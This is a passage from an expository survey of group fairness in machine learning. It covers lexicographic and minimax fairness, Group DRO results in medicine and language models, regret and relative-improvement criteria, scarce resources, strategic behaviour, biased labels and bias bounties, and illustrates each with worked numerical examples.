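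The guarantees are polynomial but far from practical for classification. At level j, with n people in the data and m in the smallest group, the algorithm runs for 256(2α + j)²n³ / (α⁴m²) rounds. For 1,000 people, a smallest group of 100 and a loose tolerance of α = 0.1, the first level alone takes about 370 billion rounds. With three groups and a 5% chance of failure, each round needs roughly half a billion oracle calls. The bound for regression is much lower. If losses are at most 1, and the maximum gradient times the diameter of the parameter space is also 1, α = 0.1 requires 230,400 gradient steps at the first level and about 15 million at the third. These are upper bounds, and the paper's main text reports no experiments that would show how many rounds the algorithms need in practice.

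### From training data to new people

The earlier generalization bound limits how much a model's group errors can differ between the training data and the population. But a model that is lexifair on the training data may not be lexifair on the population, because lexifairness depends on how the model compares with every other model in the class, and that comparison can change. If Q's training error on group 1 happened to be 0.50 instead of 0.52, the exact solution on the training data would be the half-and-half mixture, while the exact solution for the population would still be P.

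Diana and colleagues prove that approximate lexicographic fairness carries over from the training data to the population. Let β be the largest gap between training error and true error for any model and any group. A model that is approximately lexifair on the training data with tolerance α, over ℓ levels, is approximately lexifair for the population with tolerance α + 2ℓβ. With α = 0.05, β = 0.01 and three levels, the tolerance grows to 0.11. The bound depends on the number of levels because a sum of ℓ errors can be off by ℓβ. For the definition that uses ranked errors instead of sums, they prove a bound of α + 2β for any number of levels.

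For classification, the tolerance at most doubles if every group has at least a constant times ℓ²(d log n + log(K/δ)) / α² people in the data, where d is the VC dimension, K is the number of groups and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Because of the ℓ² term, going from one level to three multiplies the required size of the smallest group by nine.

The theorem holds largely because the definition is loose. Sampling error differs from model to model, and the proof includes each model's own error in its tolerance. The theorem guarantees that a model that meets the definition on the sample also meets it on the population, but both P and the half-and-half mixture meet that definition. The model's errors may therefore be quite different from those of the population's exact solution for every group except the worst-served.

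### What an approximate solution promises

Henzinger and colleagues wanted a stricter definition whose meaning people could understand. They study how to choose a representative group of people, such as a committee or a consumer panel, and measure each population's utility, so higher numbers are better. Their relaxed condition has the same structure as the exact one. If an alternative improves some place in the ranking by more than ε, it must make some worse-off place worse. They prove that this is equivalent to running the step-by-step procedure with a tolerance of at most ε at each level, provided the tolerance is the same for all options. They also observe that Diana and colleagues' algorithms meet this condition, which is stricter than the definition in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*.

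The half-and-half mixture passes this test with ε = 0.01. Switching to P would greatly help group 3 but raise the second-highest error from 0.25 to 0.50. A designer can give group 3 this reason for keeping the mixture, though its members may not find it satisfying.

A small measurement error can change which options satisfy the stricter definition. Suppose one option gives two groups utilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1001 and 0.8. The first option rightly fails the definition because the second is better for both groups. But a measurement error of 0.0002 can make 0.1001 look like 0.0999, and then the first option passes. Diana and colleagues' looser definition tolerates such errors, which is a good reason to keep it for statements about new data.

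Henzinger and colleagues argue that exact solutions are sometimes undesirable even when the measurements are perfect. Under the exact standard, giving every group a utility of 0.01 is better than giving one group 0 and all the others 1. This is the familiar objection to giving the worst-off group absolute priority, and it applies to lexifairness at every level.

Ignoring small losses can leave no acceptable option. Suppose four options give two groups (0, 0.62), (0.01, 0.58), (0.02, 0.54) and (0.03, 0.50), and differences of up to 0.02 count as insignificant. Each of the last three loses to the option before it, which gives the better-off group 0.04 more and the worse-off group only 0.01 less. But the first option loses to the last, because the three insignificant losses of 0.01 add up to a significant loss of 0.03 for the worse-off group.

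Henzinger and colleagues avoid the cycle by returning to the step-by-step procedure and using the full tolerance at every level, so that every option within ε of the best goes on to the next comparison. A solution then always exists. With a tolerance of 0.01, this rule keeps only mixtures of P and Q that use Q between 48% and 50% of the time. It rejects P, the exact lexifair model, because P's small advantage for group 1 leaves group 2 too much worse off.

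### When a smaller tolerance helps

If a tolerance of 0.01 produces the half-and-half mixture, the obvious remedy is a smaller tolerance. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) study when this works in *Lexicographic Optimization*. They call a set of achievable outcomes *stable* if a small enough tolerance brings the result of the step-by-step procedure as close as desired to the exact solution. They prove that every convex polytope, meaning the set of all mixtures of finitely many points, is stable.

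P, Q and their mixtures form a line segment, which is a simple polytope. With a tolerance of 0.001, the procedure can use Q at most 5% of the time. At 5%, the errors of groups 1, 2 and 3 are 0.501, 0.475 and 0.025. Group 3's error is now close to its exact value of 0, and a tolerance of 0.0001 would reduce it to 0.0025.

This is compatible with Diana and colleagues' description of the instability as arising for arbitrarily small α, because their models change with the tolerance. Q's error on group 1 is 0.5 + 2α, so for α = 0.001 they would use a different Q, with an error of 0.502, and group 3's error would jump to 0.25 again. They show that for every tolerance some model class produces the instability, while Abernethy and colleagues show that no single polytope produces it at every tolerance.

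Their theorem covers randomized classifiers on a fixed data set, since a yes-or-no classifier can label finitely many people in only finitely many ways. But it doesn't specify how small the tolerance must be. In the example, the tolerance must be small compared with the 0.02 by which Q is worse than P for group 1, which a designer can't know before finding the models. More computing reduces the solver's error but not the sampling error. Measuring an error rate near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.001 requires 250,000 people from that group.

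Convex sets with curved boundaries can be unstable at every tolerance. Abernethy and colleagues construct one, again with utilities, whose exact solution is (0, 0, 1). For any tolerance ε below 1, the procedure may return (−ε², ε/2, 0.75). As ε shrinks, the first two values approach the exact ones, but the third stays at 0.75 instead of approaching 1. The polytope theorem does not cover linear regression with squared error, because the achievable errors form curved sets, but realistic regression problems may still be stable.

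Whether an approximate solution counts as close to the exact one also depends on how closeness is defined. In 2023, Hartman and colleagues proved that a sufficiently accurate solver always produces a result close to the exact solution, a finding that Abernethy and colleagues explain by a difference in definitions. Hartman and colleagues count a result as close if no alternative improves some place by more than ε without making a worse-off place worse, which is the same as Henzinger and colleagues' relaxed condition. The half-and-half mixture is close to P by that measure but far from it by the measure of Abernethy and colleagues, who compare the ranked values themselves.

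Abernethy and colleagues also give a simpler way to approach the exact solution. Stated in terms of errors, it minimizes the sum of exp(c × group error) over the groups, where c is a constant large enough that the highest errors dominate the sum. For P and Q, c = 10 gives errors of about 0.509, 0.276 and 0.224, while c = 100 gives 0.501, 0.469 and 0.031. On any stable set, the result approaches the lexicographic solution as c grows. The two highest errors are never more than about (log K)/c above their exact values, but the third-highest error and those below it can converge arbitrarily slowly, even on a line segment.

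MinimaxFair's multiplicative weights can perform this minimization, but Umar Syed showed in 2010 that with a constant step size they can fail to reach the lexicographic solution. Abernethy and colleagues set the step size in round t to c/t and apply it to each group's total error so far, which makes the group's weight proportional to exp(c × its average error so far). They prove that the averaged model then approaches the minimum of the exponential objective, and so, for large c, the lexicographic solution on a polytope. A modest change to MinimaxFair might therefore produce nearly lexifair classifiers with one training run per round, if the learner is exact and the groups start with equal weights. However, the convergence theorem for large c requires such precise minimization that the number of rounds proven to be enough can grow exponentially with c.

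## When does protecting the worst-off group help, and when does it fail?

As the first section showed, using h1 for A and h2 for B removes the conflict between the groups. If the model class contained this combination, ordinary training would choose it because its overall error of 0.128 would be the lowest, and minimax training would add nothing.

### When ordinary training is enough

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that this happens under two conditions:

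1. Group membership is recoverable. The model class contains a rule that identifies each person's group from the features, as it usually does if the group label is one of them.
2. The class is expressive. Given any two models and any yes-or-no rule in the class, it also contains the model that uses the first where the rule answers yes and the second everywhere else.

Decision trees of unlimited depth meet the second condition, because a tree can split on group membership first. Linear classifiers do not.

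The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produced a model with a higher error on B than some other model in the class. The designer could use the other model for B and keep the original for everyone else. By the two conditions, this combination is in the class, and it has a lower overall error, so ordinary training would have produced it instead. Ordinary training therefore gives every group the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve for it, so the model is both minimax and lexifair.

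The theorem concerns errors on the training data, so Singh and colleagues also compared ordinary training with MinimaxFair on held-out data. They used 36 tabular data sets and five types of model, with group labels among the features. For all five types, they could reject the hypothesis that ordinary training lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by a percentage point or more relative to MinimaxFair. This included logistic regression, which does not meet the theorem's second condition. For log loss, they could not reject a comparable disadvantage to the worst-off group with logistic regression or trees of depth 8.

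These tests concern the average across data sets, so minimax training may still have helped considerably on a few of them. Also, 24 of the 36 data sets come from a single US census survey. MinimaxFair also did badly with neural networks, for which it has no convergence guarantee and ran for only 200 rounds. The results still support trying ordinary training with a flexible model first. Minimax training is more useful when the designer needs a simple model, or when group membership cannot be inferred from the features.

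### Tests in medicine and language models

Most of the recent tests use *group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), which has the same objective as minimax fairness and is common with neural networks. Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, applied it to data on 418,968 US patients whose prostates had been removed. They trained a small neural network to predict survival without using race. Group DRO minimized the highest loss among the racial groups and the whole cohort.

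The table shows two of their measures. The C-index is based on comparable pairs of patients, one from the group and one from outside it. It is the share of these pairs in which the model assigns the higher risk to the patient who died sooner. The Brier score measures the error in predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

| Group | C-index, ordinary | C-index, Group DRO | Brier score, ordinary | Brier score, Group DRO |
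|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.281 | 0.299 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.696 | 0.367 | 0.197 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.218 | 0.206 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| Other | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.224 | 0.170 |

Group DRO helped Black patients, the worst-served group under ordinary training, much more than it hurt White patients. Among patients the ordinary model placed in the highest-risk quarter, Black patients died sooner than the others, so the model had underestimated their risk. A hospital that reserved extra support for this quarter could have missed Black patients who needed it. Under Group DRO, the survival differences within each risk category were no longer statistically significant.

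This result does not contradict the theorem of Singh and colleagues. The proof does not work here because race was not a feature and because the loss function compares patients with one another, so changing one group's predictions also changes the loss for others. The size of the gains is less certain because Do and colleagues used 20% of the patients to decide when to stop training and describe no separate test set.

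With images, Group DRO helps most when a classifier trained the ordinary way learns a shortcut. In the Waterbirds data set, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites reports of significant gains for the worst group on such data. It also describes a weakness of the method. A large network can memorize the few training examples from a minority group, which brings its training error for that group close to zero and leaves Group DRO little to correct, even if the network still relies on the shortcut.

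*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning two small Llama 3.2 models on Wikipedia biographies. Minimax training was the only method that consistently narrowed the gaps in quality between groups, both in this test and in a parallel one with image generators. But quality typically fell for the best-served group as the gaps narrowed. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that the worst-served group gained, and some of the narrowing may be levelling down.

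Other work on language models applies the objective to different kinds of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, so that easy and frequent problems do not dominate training. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and chooses among existing system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Its groups include questions whose wording suggests low health or financial literacy.

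### Groups that are hard to predict

Minimax fairness can also protect the wrong group. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 0.40 for group A and 0.05 for group B, and the designer must choose between two models, s1 and s2. A group's *regret* is its error minus its lowest achievable error.

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Regret for A | Regret for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
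| s2 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Minimax fairness selects s1 because its highest group error is 0.40, compared with 0.42 for s2. Choosing s1 over s2 lowers A's error by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.24. If each group has 500 members, s1 makes 10 fewer mistakes on A and 120 more on B. Randomizing between s1 and s2 doesn't help, since any use of s2 raises A's error above 0.40. Lexicographic fairness also selects s1, because it compares the highest errors first.

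A's error is high mainly because its members are hard to predict, which no choice of model can change. Minimizing the highest regret selects s2 instead, or a mixture that uses s2 about 96% of the time if the designer may randomize.

But regret has a similar flaw, as Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) show in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Using age could reduce prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the highest regret therefore favoured non-white workers so heavily that the predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average income.

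Han and colleagues propose measuring each group's *relative improvement*, the share of its possible gain that it actually receives:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone. The designer maximizes the lowest relative improvement of any group over this baseline. In North Dakota, this gave both groups 57% of their possible gain, whereas minimizing regret gave non-white workers 82% and white workers −74%. If the baseline is in the model class, the criterion never leaves a group worse off than the baseline.

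The proposal comes from bargaining theory. It treats the groups as the parties and the baseline as the outcome if they fail to agree. For two groups, it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the only solution that satisfies four conditions. One of these, scale invariance, means that rescaling one group's losses does not change the choice. Unequal predictability is common. In census data, the two groups had roughly equal possible gains in only 27% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature.

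In the example, with a baseline error of 0.50 for both groups, s1 gives A 100% of its possible gain and B 44%, while s2 gives A 80% and B 98%. The criterion selects s2. If randomization is allowed, it uses s1 about 24% of the time, which gives errors of about 0.415 for A and 0.118 for B. The criterion protects A more than regret does, because the 0.02 that A loses under s2 is a fifth of its possible gain.

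But the answer depends on the baseline. If A's baseline error were 0.42, s2 would give A no improvement, and s1 would rank higher under the criterion. The designer must also estimate each group's lowest achievable error, which is difficult for a small group. Han and colleagues' error bound grows as the smallest possible gain shrinks. They do not consider their criterion best for every purpose, and advise designers to decide first which conditions matter in their setting.

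Diana and colleagues' original work already contains a reply to the example, relaxed minimax fairness, which permits s2 when γ = 0.42. A plot of overall error against γ would show how much a small increase in A's error can reduce overall error. But the relaxed version minimizes overall error, so it would still choose s1 if A made up more than 12/13 of the population. It guarantees a small, predictable group only that its error will not exceed γ, which may be far above the error that group could have.

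### Scarce resources

The first section's case against equality was strongest where helping one person takes nothing from another. When a clinic has too few appointments or a school has too few places, giving one to someone leaves someone else without. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study max-min fairness under such scarcity in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*. They measure each group's benefit as the number of successful allocations per member, such as appointments that go to people who are ill, and maximize the lowest group's benefit.

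In this setting, maximizing the worst-off group's benefit usually makes the groups' benefits equal. If one group benefits more, the clinic can move appointments to the other until the benefits are equal. If the groups also have equal rates of illness, max-min fairness coincides with *equal opportunity*, which gives ill people in every group the same chance of an appointment. The proof assumes that the clinic uses all its appointments, that every group could benefit from more, and that the clinic can adjust its decisions separately for each group.

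Max-min fairness can be very wasteful. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two equally large groups, and an appointment finds an ill patient 80% of the time in group 1 but only 20% in group 2, where the model has less information. Max-min fairness gives 20 appointments to group 1 and 80 to group 2, finding 16 ill patients in each. Giving all the appointments to group 1 would find 80. If the success rate in group 2 were 1%, max-min fairness would find only about two ill patients in total.

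Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest *proportional fairness*, which for two equal groups maximizes the product of their benefits. In both versions of the example, it divides the appointments equally and finds 50 and 40.5 ill patients on average. They prove that it achieves at least half of the maximum when the two groups are the same size and the predicted probabilities are accurate. Their other proposal equalizes each group's benefit as a share of what the group would receive if it got every appointment. This is relative improvement again, with a baseline of zero appointments.

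### People who respond to the model

People may change their features to obtain a better decision, and some groups can do this more easily than others. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) give the example of students whose families can pay for tutoring that raises test scores without making them much better prepared for college. In their model, the designer publishes a classifier, and people then change their features if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The designer aims to minimize the highest group error, measured after these changes.

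They give algorithms for this problem. If people respond to a mixture of classifiers, the mixture's error is no longer the average of the individual classifiers' errors, and the usual no-regret methods fail. The designer must therefore draw one classifier at random and announce it before anyone responds. In experiments with linear classifiers, their method protected the worst-off group better than methods that ignored strategic behaviour.

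Lowering the highest group error rate may not reduce harm. Suppose a college wants to admit applicants whose true scores are at least 60. True scores in groups A and B are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but everyone in A, the richer group, pays to add 10 points, which no one in B can afford. With a cutoff of 60, the college wrongly accepts 10% of A and makes no mistakes about B. The minimax cutoff is 65, which gives each group an error rate of 5%. This cutoff halves the undeserved acceptances in A, but it also rejects qualified people in B. A designer who cares about wrongful rejections would have to limit those directly.

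### Small samples and biased labels

The generalization bounds in earlier sections show that a designer can promise less when a group is small. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that limited data can also shift errors from one group to another. They study a single linear model for two groups, with a chosen weight on each group's error. Estimating the model from a sample may increase the weighted average error only slightly, yet raise one group's error and lower the other's. The estimated model can therefore make a different trade-off between the groups from the one the designer chose.

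Collecting more data helps, but which group to sample depends on what the designer already knows. If the designer knows the distribution of each group's features, they should sample more from groups that have more weight, noisier outcomes or more variable features. If the designer doesn't know the distribution and the features predict outcomes very differently in the two groups, samples of similar size are better.

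Minimax training can make a shortage of data worse by concentrating on a few cases. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust* (2026) describes group weights collapsing onto a single hard group when the data set is small and the step size is large. One of its groups, women with squamous cell lung cancer, had five training scans. The proposed remedy is a penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal.

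Biased labels are a deeper problem, because minimax training may select the biased model. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, were qualified, but past managers rejected 20 of the qualified applicants in B and recorded them as unsuitable. A model that reproduces the managers' decisions has a measured error of zero for both groups. A model that identifies every qualified applicant has a measured error of 0.20 for B, so minimax fairness rules it out. Equal-error fairness does not help either, since the biased model's measured errors are equal.

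Requiring equal acceptance rates would rule out the biased model here. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) cites earlier work showing that some fairness constraints can improve accuracy on representative data when the training data are corrupted. Choosing a suitable constraint requires a view about how the data were corrupted, which can't be worked out from the recorded errors alone.

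### Bias bounties

Globus-Harris and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the trade-off between groups. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. In a *bias bounty*, outsiders look for groups that a model serves worse than it could. The procedure has four steps:

1. A participant submits a group and a model that should do better on it.
2. The company tests the submission on held-out data. It accepts the submission if the reduction in the group's error, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is large enough.
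3. The company adds a rule to its system: use the new model for members of this group and the existing system for everyone else.
4. If the change has made an earlier group worse off, the company adds a repair, which sends members of that group back to an earlier version that served them better.

Suppose the company begins with s1 and a participant submits group B with s2. In the updated system, B's error falls by 0.24 to 0.06, while A's stays at 0.40. Minimax fairness required a choice between s1 and s2 because it searched a fixed class, but here the class grows with every accepted submission. Step 1 also deals with groups that are hard to predict, since a participant earns nothing for identifying a high error without showing how to reduce it.

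Repairs are necessary because groups overlap. An update for young people, for example, also changes the predictions for young women, which may raise the error for women as a whole. The process must eventually end, because every accepted update or repair lowers overall error by at least a set minimum. The company can therefore limit its total payments in advance.

The protection for earlier groups is approximate. A group's error may exceed the lowest error it had under any earlier version by up to ε divided by the group's share of the population, where ε sets the threshold for accepting submissions. With ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.05 for a group with 20% of the population, but it is 1 for a group with 1%, so that group has no protection. A smaller ε requires much more data. At 0.01, about 1.3 billion held-out people are sufficient for 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, though far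 fewer may be enough in practice.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on census data from four US states, submitting 11 groups defined by race, sex or age, one after another. Overall error fell, and no group's error rose after the company had accepted an update for it. But they measured this on the same held-out data used to accept updates and make repairs, so it is weak evidence about new people. Groups still waiting for an update had no protection. In Oregon, updates for young and middle-aged people significantly raised the error for Native residents. The order of submissions also mattered. On New York employment data, the final error for Black residents differed by 0.065 between two orders.

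The idea builds on *multicalibration*, which corrects predicted probabilities within many overlapping groups with little loss of accuracy. Clinical results from a 2025 study, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, suggest that such corrections can work in practice. The study adjusted models for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. In one group of patients, this reduced calibration error within subgroups by 22.3% without making the model any worse at ranking patients by risk.

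Bias bounties have drawbacks that minimax training avoids. Like separate models, they require knowing each person's group at prediction time, which the law may forbid. A company must also be willing to act on what outsiders find. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that companies running their own programmes have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use the results.

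A bounty also cannot correct biased labels or supply missing features, because the company judges every submission on its existing data. But if A's error stays at 0.40 after many people have tried to reduce it, Globus-Harris and colleagues would take that as evidence that the company needs better data about A.
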